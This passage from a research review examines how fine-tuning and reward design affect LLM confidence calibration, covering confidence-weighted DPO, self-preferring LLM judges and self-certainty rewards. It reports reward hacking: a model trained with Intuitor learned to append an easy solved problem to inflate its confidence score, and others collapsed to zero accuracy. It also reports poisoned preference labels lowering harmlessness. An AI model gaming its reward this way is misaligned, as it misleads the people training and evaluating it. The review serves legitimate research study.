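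The table is weaker evidence that the biased reward caused the overconfidence. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than supervised fine-tuning, but across the tests with and without reasoning, ECE rose in 11 of 24 comparisons and fell in 13. Higher accuracy explains part of the fall. The third row is a more direct test, because a quarter of its single-turn training prompts asked for a rating and the original reward model scored the result. This undid the improvement in ECE and lowered AUROC on Llama, as one would expect if high ratings earn more reward, but it changed almost nothing on Mistral.

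The design of both rewards also limits how accurate the ratings can become. PPO-C's reward varies in proportion to s, so the best rating is 10 when the expected score is above average and 0 when it is below. A rating of 7 is never the best choice, even for a model that is right 70% of the time. PPO-M contrasts ratings of 7 to 10 with ratings of 0 to 3, but its loss does not distinguish 7 from 10. Rewarding the accurate number requires a different scoring rule, such as the Brier score.

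PPO-M and PPO-C did little harm to general ability. On MT-Bench (80 conversations) and Arena-Hard (500 technical requests), the Llama model scored 8.00 and 14.6 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 and 14.1 with PPO-M, and 7.87 and 13.7 with PPO-C. The supervised fine-tuned model scored much lower, at 7.34 and 10.0. Strengthening the PPO-C correction by raising w from 0.5 to 2 reduced ECE on the common-sense questions from 0.155 to 0.046, but also lowered the Arena-Hard score from 14.7 to 13.7.

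The PPO-M loss also works directly on a DPO model. On Mistral, it lowered average ECE from 0.329 to 0.184 and raised AUROC from 0.564 to 0.657, a larger AUROC gain than either PPO method achieved. However, ordinary DPO on the same extra answers, without ratings, reached 0.241 and 0.609, so roughly half of the benefit came from the additional data.

### The same answer from someone else

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is labelled as its own or the user's. The chat format labels text as written by either the user or the assistant, which is the model itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model an MMLU question with an answer, placing the same answer once in the assistant's turn and once in the user's, and asked each time how likely it was to be right. They did this for all four options of every question, so at least three of every four answers in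 the assistant's turn were ones the model would not have picked.

Confidence was measured in three ways: the probability of "true" when the model was asked if the answer is correct, a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Across six instruct models, confidence was higher for the assistant's answer by 15.8 points on the first measure, 18.1 on the second and 26.8 on the third. The effect varied widely between models. On the seven phrases, it was 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 46.1 for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, it was 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on the three measures. On three sets of open questions, the average effect ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points.

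Since only one of the four options can be right, confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, it added up to between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they came from the assistant. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have produced higher totals for the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident, but they did not test this explanation.

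The prompts for stated confidence differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer. One asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", which may account for part of the gap. The experiment also can't show whether preference tuning created the effect, because base models have no assistant's turn.

Because of this effect, showing the model its own answer as if the user had written it is a simple way to improve its calibration. Averaged over the six models, this lowered ECE from 0.288 to 0.190 for the probability of "true", from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for phrases. The corresponding base models scored 0.096, 0.393 and 0.340, so the change closed only about half of the gap for the probability of "true" but made phrases better calibrated than in the base models.

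Other evidence comes from probabilities alone. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer either shown or replaced by "xx". In most conditions they also gave it advice supposedly from another model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. Yet it gave too much weight to opposing advice compared with supporting advice, so a model can overrate its answers and still abandon them too easily when challenged.

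### Stated confidence and probabilities can diverge

The own-answer effect appears in both stated confidence and answer probabilities. Leng and colleagues report results only on stated confidence, and Fein and colleagues report how reward models score confident wording. Neither group measured the tuned language model's answer probabilities, and one cannot infer them from its stated confidence.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with the probability of the chosen option in 30 models on eight tasks with fixed options. Across questions, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.135. It was no lower for instruct models (0.172) than for base models (0.118), so there is no sign that tuning weakened a correlation that used to be strong. But stated confidence was less well calibrated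 in the instruct models, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287, against 0.191 in the base models.

Researchers also disagree about whether written ratings or answer probabilities are better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that the ranking can change with the method of measurement even when the answers are the same. PPO-M could therefore make a model's written ratings more accurate without improving a filter based on answer probabilities.

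### When a model grades its own output

Some training schemes have a model grade its own answers and learn from the grades. Averaging many grades would cancel out random errors with a mean of zero, but not a consistent preference for confident wording. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 1.5 for a confident tone. A confident wrong answer then scores higher than a hedged correct one, however many grades are averaged, and training on the grades makes the confident tone more common.

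The own-answer effect raises confidence in some answers more than others. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found it most pronounced for a group of wrong answers that got almost no confidence when they came from the user, but up to 60% when they came from the assistant. This narrows the gap between right and wrong answers, so it can also harm their ranking. If the effect added the same amount to every answer, it would matter for fixed thresholds and for comparisons with answers from other sources, but not for GRPO.

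Studies of models as judges find a similar bias in favour of the judge's own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), several recent models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did. The size of the bias depends on how it is measured. One judge ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors' answers but gave it fewer points than other judges did.

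Such comparisons can make incompetence look like favouritism, because a model that gets a question wrong will often miss the same kind of mistake in anyone's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

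Style is another confounder, since a judge may like the way it writes. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by having models judge selections instead of written text. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Hiding the author should therefore remove this part of the bias, but not a preference for confident wording, which the judge would still see in the text.

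Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted rewards. With the total amount of error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Failing to reward right answers only weakens the push towards them, while rewarding wrong answers also pushes the model towards mistakes. They also found that the reward was less closely tied to the model's confidence when the model acted as judge than when majority voting set the reward, but the tie could remain strong on wrong answers.

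## Filtering and weighting training data by confidence

Training a model on its own confident answers predates large language models. In 2013, Lee proposed letting a network label pictures itself and then continue training on these pseudo-labels, since labels for image classification are expensive. Some pseudo-labels will be wrong, and *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes how a network that trains on its own mistakes becomes more confident in them and then harder to correct, an effect called confirmation bias.

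They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 4,000 labelled images, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4%, compared with 19.3% for a network trained only on the labelled images. With 500 labelled images, pseudo-labelling did worse, at 52.4% compared with 43.6%. (These comparisons are rough because the pseudo-labelling figures come from validation images and the others from test images.) The network's certainty in its wrong predictions rose sharply during training. Arazo and colleagues reduced the 52.4% error rate to 13.7% with two changes. They put at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100, and they used mixup, which lowers the network's confidence by training it on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. Neither change alone brought the error below 32%.

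This plain method used every pseudo-label. Many other methods accept only pseudo-labels whose confidence exceeds a threshold, so they depend on the confidence level. In *Do not trust what you trust*, Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) found that pseudo-label methods are significantly miscalibrated, and pointed to a training objective that pushes predictions on unlabelled images towards certainty. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (2023) proposes recalibrating the network with a temperature before selecting pseudo-labels.

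Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, applied the idea to PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter base model from Google. They sampled 32 worked solutions to each training question, took the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label, and fine-tuned the model on every solution that reached it. Training used no answer key, and majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Later methods use the majority answer to compute a reward for reinforcement learning.

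Huang and colleagues describe their method as training on high-confidence solutions, but they kept questions with a low vote share, so the vote share acted as a weight. A question on which 30 of 32 samples agreed contributed 30 solutions, and one on which 8 agreed contributed 8. Wrong majorities tended to be small, so they added little noise, and a plot of accuracy against vote share showed good calibration. If a tuned model's samples nearly always agreed, every question would contribute about 32 solutions and have about the same weight.

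### What inflated confidence does to a weight

For preference data, a simple calculation shows how much a pair of answers should count. Suppose the label on a pair is right with probability c. Training on the pair moves the model by some amount g towards the answer with the better label. If the label is wrong, the model moves just as far in the wrong direction. The expected movement towards the better answer is therefore

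c·g − (1 − c)·g = (2c − 1)·g

A label with c = 1 gives the full expected push, one with c = 0.75 gives half, and one with c = 0.5 gives none. With DPO, the two movements are equal only at the start of training, and the expected push shrinks as the model comes to favour the better answer.

A weight of 2c − 1 makes each pair count in proportion to the expected amount the model learns from it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) arrives at the same form from a model of label errors. It gives the probability of the observed label as ½ + (w − ½)·m, where w is the label's reliability and m, between −1 and 1, measures how strongly the model's prediction agrees with the label. At w = ½ the probability is ½ whatever the model predicts, so the pair has no influence. When w is below ½, the pair trains the model toward the opposite label.

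This weight is very sensitive to inflated confidence. If c is really 0.60 and the model estimates it as 0.95, the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.9, so a nearly uninformative pair counts 4.5 times as much as it should. If the weight were c itself, it would rise by a factor of only 1.6.

The table gives the share of the total weight that falls on wrong labels in a hypothetical set of 200 pairs. Labels are right 95% of the time for half the pairs and 60% of the time for the other half, and tuning raises confidence in the two groups to 0.98 and 0.95, respectively.

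| | Accurate confidence (0.95 / 0.60) | Inflated confidence (0.98 / 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Weight c | 18.5% | 22.2% |
| Weight 2c − 1 | 11.4% | 21.9% |
| Keep the more confident half | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Weighting pairs by 2c − 1 halves the influence of wrong labels when confidence is accurate, but has almost no effect when confidence is inflated. The filter in the last row depends only on rank, so it selects the same 100 pairs in both cases. But it also discards 60 correct labels, so a good weight can be preferable when the confidence level is right.

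### A small annotator fitted to human labels

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use exactly this weight in a method called Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO). The confidence comes from a separate and much smaller model, the annotator. The method has three steps:

1. Turn a small pretrained model (OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B) into a reward model that gives each answer a score s, training it with the usual reward-model loss on 30% of the labelled pairs.
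2. Have the annotator score both answers in each remaining pair, without using the original label. The answer with the higher score, s⁺, becomes the preferred one, and the other has the score s⁻.
3. Train the larger model on these new labels, multiplying the loss on each pair by C = 2·(σ(s⁺ − s⁻) − 0.5).

The annotator's confidence c that its own label is right is σ(s⁺ − s⁻), so the weight C equals 2c − 1. A score gap of 0.41 gives a confidence of 0.60 and a weight of 0.2, and a gap of 2.94 gives a confidence of 0.95 and a weight of 0.9.

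Afzali and colleagues combined the weight with DPO and two of its variants: IPO, which limits how far training widens the gap between the answers, and rDPO, which corrects for an assumed rate of wrong labels. They used conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness (HH-RLHF), summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), and UltraFeedback, whose original labels come from GPT-4. The figures, averaged over the three datasets, are the share of test prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the answer from the same model after supervised fine-tuning only.

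| Larger model and loss | Original labels | Small model's labels, no weights | CW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B, DPO | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| OPT 13B, IPO | 58.3% | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| OPT 13B, rDPO | 56.3% | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DPO | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, IPO | 74.6% | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, rDPO | 73.5% | 74.6% | 77.3% |

CW-PO comes first in every row, on average 3.4 points above the unweighted labels. Part of this gain comes from better labels rather than from the weights, because the two methods use different kinds of annotator. The unweighted baseline, an earlier method by Tao and Li, trains the small model with supervised fine-tuning and DPO and compares answers by their probabilities. On HH-RLHF and its two halves, annotators of this kind agreed with the human label 54.9% of the time, against 64.8% for the scoring annotators that CW-PO uses.

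A filtering experiment avoids this problem, since it varies only how many of the annotator's labels the larger model trains on. These are averages over HH-RLHF and its two halves:

| Most confident pairs kept | 100% | 75% | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 66.7% | 67.3% | 67.8% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% | 66.9% |

Training on less than a third of the data gave the best results, so the annotator's confidence separates better pairs from worse ones. This filter needs only the ranking of pairs by confidence. CW-PO scored 71.8% and 72.7% on the same data, which Afzali and colleagues take as evidence that weighting beats filtering. But comparing the two sets of runs is a poor test of this, because with human labels, Qwen2.5 7B scored 61.8% on HH-RLHF in the filtering experiment and 71.1% in the main results.

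The best evidence that the level of confidence matters comes from a comparison of four weight formulas on Qwen models. All four rank the pairs in the same order, apart from ties, but space the weights differently. The formula 2c − 1 scored 72.7%, plain c scored 69.4%, the score gap capped at 1 scored 68.4%, and a fifth of the gap with the same cap scored 70.1%. The lowest-scoring formula gives full weight to every pair with a gap of 1 or more, even though c is only 0.73 at a gap of 1. Moderately reliable labels therefore count as much as certain ones, much as they would if confidence were inflated. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and scores in the main experiments often varied by two to four points between parts of the test set.

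CW-PO also beat DPO on the full set of human labels while using only 30% of them, by 68.8% to 66.4% for OPT 1.3B and 70.6% to 65.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. This is surprising because its annotator disagrees with people on about a third of the pairs. Human labels contain mistakes and arbitrary choices, and the weights reduce the influence of close calls, which may explain the result. The annotator and the model that scores the results are also both reward models, so they could favor similar responses. That can't be the whole explanation, because CW-PO still beat training on the original labels in the main experiments when GPT-4 was the judge, by 70.6% to 66.3% on average.

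### Whether the separate annotator explains the success

There is good reason to expect the annotator's confidence to be calibrated, because its loss is the cross-entropy of human choices, which pulls σ(s⁺ − s⁻) towards how often people make that choice. Xie and colleagues point out that DPO also fits preference probabilities by maximum likelihood, but does not fit the model's answer probabilities. CW-PO takes its confidence from the fitted preference probability.

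Afzali and colleagues call the score "well-calibrated" because it lies between 0 and 1, but they report no ECE. One of their examples gives some reason to doubt that it is calibrated. A user wants to get away with not paying taxes, neither answer addresses this, and the annotator prefers the one that the human rejected, with a weight of 0.9999. If its confidence were calibrated to human choices, it should disagree with the human on only one in 20,000 pairs with that weight. Small models trained for five epochs, as these were, can easily become overconfident.

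The annotator also stops working when the answers change. In an online version of the experiment, the larger model (Qwen2.5 3B) wrote new answers throughout training and the annotator labelled them. CW-PO then scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF, against 56.3% without weights and 85.3% with a dedicated reward model. On TL;DR the figures were 46.2%, 44.1% and 66.9% respectively. Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to distribution shift, since the new answers differ from those the annotator learned from. Confidence fitted to labels is thus useful near the labelled data, but weighting by it helps little elsewhere.

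It also passes on errors in the labels. When Afzali and colleagues marked harmful answers as preferred in part of the annotator's training data, the larger model's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% when 5% of the labels were changed this way to 65.1% when 20% were.

These results fit the idea that CW-PO works because its confidence comes from a separate base model fitted to labels, but no experiment tests this directly. A direct test would use the same weighting but take confidence from a preference-tuned model, ideally the one being trained.

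### Confidence from a tuned model

*Confidence as a Reward* measures the confidence of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a tuned model. The measure, CRew, is the average probability the model assigns to the tokens in the final answer, given the reasoning before it. In RewardMATH, one of ten solutions to each problem is correct, so chance is 10%. Choosing the solution with the highest CRew was right 27.1% of the time, compared with 16.6% when the same model verified each solution and 13.3% when it graded them. When the model chose among 16 of its own solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 72.2% with CRew and 67.4% with verification. These tests depend only on how CRew ranks solutions to the same problem, so they don't measure calibration. The ranking is evidently still good enough in this model to be useful.

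In the same paper, low-confidence correct solutions made better training data than high-confidence ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 30 solutions to each MATH training problem, and the wrong ones were removed using an answer key. Three different models then each scored the remaining solutions by CRew. For each set of scores, a base model, Llama 3 8B, was trained once on the highest-confidence solutions and once on the lowest-confidence ones. The low-confidence solutions gave better results all three times, perhaps because they are more varied. This does not support training on low-confidence pseudo-labels, because without the answer key, a filter for low confidence would mostly select mistakes.

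CRew-DPO, the training method in the same paper, also relies on an answer key. It pairs every correct solution to a problem with every wrong one and keeps the pairs with the largest confidence gap in favor of the correct solution, ten per problem for MATH. Because the answer key determines which solution is preferred, overconfidence can't make a wrong answer the preferred one. After one round, accuracy at solving MATH500 problems rose from 71.2% to 75.0%, compared with 73.0% for DPO on randomly chosen pairs. The score on RewardMATH, which tests how well the model judges solutions, rose from 27.1% to 36.0%, compared with 29.2% for random pairs. A second round raised the RewardMATH score to 38.7%, but MATH500 accuracy fell back to 71.4%.

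Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, train a model without an answer key. They are concerned that a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions, and that rewarding answers by vote share then rewards the faulty reasoning too. Their method, CORE-PO, samples five solutions to a question from the model in training, asks the same model whether the reasoning and the answer are each right, and multiplies the probabilities it gives to "true" in the two cases. DPO then trains the model to prefer the solution with the higher product. One version asks about the whole reasoning at once, and another asks about each step and averages the results, but neither was consistently better.

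Both source models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are tuned, and the method uses only the ranking of solutions to the same question. It improved accuracy on all four main tests. Qwen's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 30.6% to 37.5%, compared with 34.3% for a similar method based on vote share. On the hardest MATH problems, both methods raised accuracy from 45.4% to 49.6%.

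Confidence rose faster than accuracy, however. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama's average confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the share of solutions with correct reasoning, as judged by OpenAI's o4-mini, rose only from 79.2% to 81.5%. The gap grew from 5 points to 13.5. The paper does not report ECE, but it cannot be smaller than this gap. A method that needs only the ranking can therefore work on a tuned model and still leave its confidence level further from its accuracy than before, which would harm any later step that uses confidence as a threshold or a weight. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence could also reinforce wrong reasoning.

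Their confidence signal was still useful when they had an answer key. Rewarding Llama only for correct answers on ARC-Challenge lowered the share of correct reasoning from 79.2% to 73.6%, because the model learned to discuss every option at length and made mistakes in doing so. Adding confidence in the reasoning to the reward raised the share to 81.9%.

### Keeping up with a model that changes

A model's confidence drifts as it trains, so weights based on that confidence need continual adjustment. Luo and colleagues compute their reliability weights from the margins of the model in training, meaning how strongly it prefers one answer to the other relative to the starting model. These margins grow as the model becomes more confident, and that growth alone would lead a method with a fixed cut-off to treat more and more labels as unreliable. They therefore divide every margin by a measure of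 the margins' current spread. This keeps the weights the same if training doubles every margin, but it cannot correct for training that inflates some margins much more than others.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns the adjustment instead, replacing the margin u with σ(a·u + b), where a small network sets a and b for each pair during training.

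Luo and colleagues tested their method by reversing 10% to 30% of the labels in a preference dataset. The method's win rate did not fall as the share of reversed labels grew, and it exceeded that of ordinary DPO on clean labels. They also prove a limit on every such method. Suppose people prefer one answer to the other by 60 to 40, and a single label is as likely to have been reversed as not. Even someone who knew the exact split would be wrong 40% of the time about whether the label had been reversed. With a split of 95 to 5, the error falls to 5%. Confidence can therefore be used to identify wrong labels where one answer is clearly better, but on close pairs it can only be used to reduce their weight.

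## Confidence as the reward, on base and on tuned models

Filtering and weighting methods use confidence to set how much a training example counts. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses the model's confidence as its only reward. It needs questions but no answers, and on mathematics it came close to reinforcement learning with an answer key. It is less clear whether such rewards still help after preference tuning, because experiments on tuned models have given opposite results.

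### Self-certainty in place of an answer key

Intuitor takes GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to one question, and changes only the score. For each question, it

1. samples a group of answers, seven in the main experiments;
2. scores each answer by its self-certainty, u;
3. converts the score to an advantage, A = (u − group mean) / group standard deviation;
4. makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

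With an answer key, u would be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here u is self-certainty, the average of −log(V · p) over all V tokens in the vocabulary and all positions in the answer, where p is the probability the model gives a token at a position.

Suppose four answers have self-certainties of 16, 17, 18 and 21. Their GRPO advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Shifting or rescaling every score leaves the advantages unchanged, so scores of 18.00, 18.01, 18.02 and 18.05 give the same advantages. If a tuned model is almost equally certain of all its answers, GRPO reinforces the tiny differences between them as strongly as it would large ones.

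Self-certainty also differs from what most people would call being sure. It averages over the whole vocabulary with equal weight, so it depends heavily on how low a probability the model gives to tokens it would never choose. In the earlier example with a vocabulary of four, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 scored 2.08. Probabilities of 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 and 0.001 score higher, at 2.42, although the model favors two tokens equally. Entropy weights each token by its probability and reverses the order, giving 0.17 for the first case and 0.71 for the second (lower is more certain).

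Zhao and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems from MATH. They tested it on mathematics and two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (writing programs) and CRUXEval (predicting a program's output).

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| GRPO with an answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
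| Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Intuitor scored slightly below the run with an answer key on mathematics and well above it on programming, which neither had trained on. After ten of the 58 training steps, Intuitor had already reached 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, a little above its final scores, while the run with an answer key was still improving. Some of the mathematical gain came from learning the chat format. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B produced repetitive text at first and scored 0.2% on GSM8K, but reached 71.1% by the end of training.

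In a short run from a base model, training raised self-certainty on MATH500 and also made it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues measured this separation with a Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic is equivalent to AUROC, and Intuitor did better on it than GRPO with an answer key. However, the test pools answers to different questions, while GRPO depends on the ranking of answers to the same question.

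The method is fragile. When a frozen copy of the base model computed self-certainty, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to append an easy, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the score and ruined its accuracy. Computing self-certainty with the current model avoided this. The learning rate also matters. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then got worse, but at 1 × 10⁻⁶ it rose from 63.6% to 75.0% on MATH500, the same as when it was trained with an answer key. Starting from a base model is not enough either, since the accuracy of base Llama 3.2 3B stayed near zero.

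### Low entropy as the reward

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward low average entropy instead. They call the method RENT, and all six models they trained were instruct models. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of model and test. In 25 of them it rose further than with a reward that only checked the answer's format, so most of the gains go beyond formatting. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including a control with rewards assigned at random:

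| | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| Random reward | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% |
| Intuitor | 92.9% | 78.3% | 52.5% | 20.0% | 33.7% |
| RENT | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% |

AMC and AIME are school mathematics competitions. Random rewards account for about a third of RENT's average gain, so a substantial part of the gain comes from confidence itself.

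Except on GSM8K, the models that made these gains had trained on the test questions, without the answers. On GSM8K, where training and test questions were separate, five of the six models gained about one percentage point or less, though most of them had little room to improve. The sixth, Mistral 7B, rose from 38.1% to 49.2%.

Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that a model can be confidently wrong and that such calibration errors "can cause RENT to fail catastrophically". They still describe the models as well calibrated overall because accuracy and confidence rose together during training. This doesn't establish good calibration, since both can rise while the gap between them grows, as happened with CORE-PO, and they report no ECE. They also found that accuracy was only weakly related to the entropy of the final answer's tokens, and more strongly related to entropy over the last part of the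 whole response.

### Early gains that fade

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, compared three rewards: self-certainty, low entropy, and the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. They proved, for a simplified model with a separate parameter for every possible choice, that training on any of the three lowers entropy. In their experiments with real models, accuracy often rose and then fell. With self-certainty as the reward, MATH500 accuracy changed as follows:

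| Training steps | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, base | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

The general base model improved for about 20 steps but ended below where it started. The base model with extra mathematical pretraining kept improving. According to the abstract, instruct models improve little, but the only instruct model in these results got steadily worse, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 86.0% to 74.5%. The other two rewards reduced its MATH500 performance at least as much.

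Results for two other models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, complicate the contrast. Zhang and colleagues call them base models, but Qwen's developers use these names for the post-trained versions and add "Base" to the names of the base versions. Qwen3-4B's initial score of 50% on the 2025 AIME also suggests that it was post-trained. When the reward was self-certainty, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500 fell from the start, but when the reward was low entropy, it rose from 59.1% to 79.8% after 60 steps. Shorter answers may explain much of that gain. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B sometimes found the right answer but kept checking it until it reached the length limit, so it gave no final answer.

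The general base model's early gain came from formatting. Zhang and colleagues sorted 496 of its MATH500 answers by correctness and format. Answers in the wrong format fell from 67 to 3 after 20 steps and 2 after 40. They report that the number of correct answers, in any format, went from 291 to 289 to 235 over the same period. The 235 appears to be a mistake, because their own breakdown has 261 correct answers and 235 wrong ones, and 261 matches the 52.6% accuracy at that step. Either way, the model learned in the first 20 steps to put answers it could already find into the required format, then got worse at finding them over the next 20.

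Longer training can reduce a model's accuracy to zero. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while accuracy on validation questions fell from 73.43% to zero. The current model computed the reward throughout, so updating the scorer does not reliably prevent the model from exploiting the reward. Collapse also occurred when He and colleagues compared five confidence rewards.

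### Mixing a base model with its tuned version

To find out why instruct models respond differently, Zhang and colleagues blended the parameters of a base model and its instruct version:

θ = r · θ(instruct) + (1 − r) · θ(base)

They trained each blend with self-certainty as the reward and compared its progress with its initial entropy.

| Share of instruct weights, r | Initial entropy | Gain from training |
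|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.812 | clear |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | clear |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | clear |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | clear |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | little or none |
| 1 (instruct) | 0.377 | little or none |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that confidence rewards need a model with high initial entropy. Their results fit this, but the evidence for a threshold is weak. The blends on either side of it differ in entropy by only 0.053, much less than the 0.323 between the base model and the 15% blend, which both improved. Zhang and colleagues report no blends between 20% and 100%.

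Besides entropy, every other property that differs between the base and instruct models can change with r, including knowledge of the answer format and the relation between confidence and correctness. Zhang and colleagues did not measure ECE or AUROC for any blend. They use "overconfidence" to mean that the model settles on an answer too early, which they infer from how rarely it uses words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps".

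### Lost headroom or a damaged ranking

Two explanations fit the blending experiment. Tuning may leave little room for improvement, because an instruct model already uses the right format and its samples resemble each other, so a reward has few better answers to reinforce. Or tuning may damage confidence, so that the model's most confident answer is no longer its best. A high ECE alone cannot explain why Intuitor fails, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt with each other, and the overall level of confidence has no effect.

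Training with an answer key helps to separate the two, because that reward does not depend on confidence at all. If a tuned model gains little even then, it has little headroom. Lu and colleagues report average accuracy over twelve mathematics and science tests for several rewards, and the gains over the starting model were as follows:

| Reward | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, base |
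|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +2.9 points | +12.1 points |
| Majority vote | +2.4 points | +11.5 points |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | +0.2 points | +10.5 points |

The tuned Llama model had much less room to improve than the base model, which explains why its gains were small. But majority voting, which also uses no answer key, achieved most of the available gain on Llama, while self-certainty achieved almost none. On the base model, self-certainty achieved most of the available gain. Poor ranking by self-certainty is a plausible reason why Intuitor missed even the small gains available on Llama. The two models come from different families, though, so tuning may not be the cause. The figures also make all these rewards look better than they are, because Lu and colleagues used labelled validation questions to choose the best point in each run.

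Other results on tuned models are more favourable, so preference tuning does not always make confidence rewards useless. Zhao and colleagues trained the same Llama model with Intuitor, and its accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.6% on MATH and from 68.8% to 72.3% on GSM8K. Training with an answer key instead raised MATH accuracy more, to 49.4%, but GSM8K accuracy slightly less. RENT improved every instruct model tested, and Intuitor also improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the RENT experiments.

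Differences in settings may explain part of the disagreement. RENT used the lower learning rate that fixed Qwen2.5-7B's training in the Intuitor experiments, and it adapted models to the same questions it tested them on. The missing measurement is the AUROC of self-certainty among answers to the same question, taken before training for the base model, the blends and the instruct model. If the AUROC stayed the same across the blends while the gains disappeared, less room to improve would be the better explanation. If it fell towards 0.5 near r = 0.2, the problem would be that self-certainty had become worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

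### Self-feedback and the claim of restored calibration

A method called RLSF appears to contradict the idea that confidence rewards make calibration worse. van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, say that it restores well-behaved calibration. It works in three steps:

1. For each question, take the model's ten most probable first tokens and let the model complete an answer from each.
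2. Score each answer by its probability gap, the difference between the most probable token and the runner-up, averaged over the tokens of the final answer.
3. Rank the answers by this score and use the rankings as preference data, either to train a reward model for PPO or directly in DPO.

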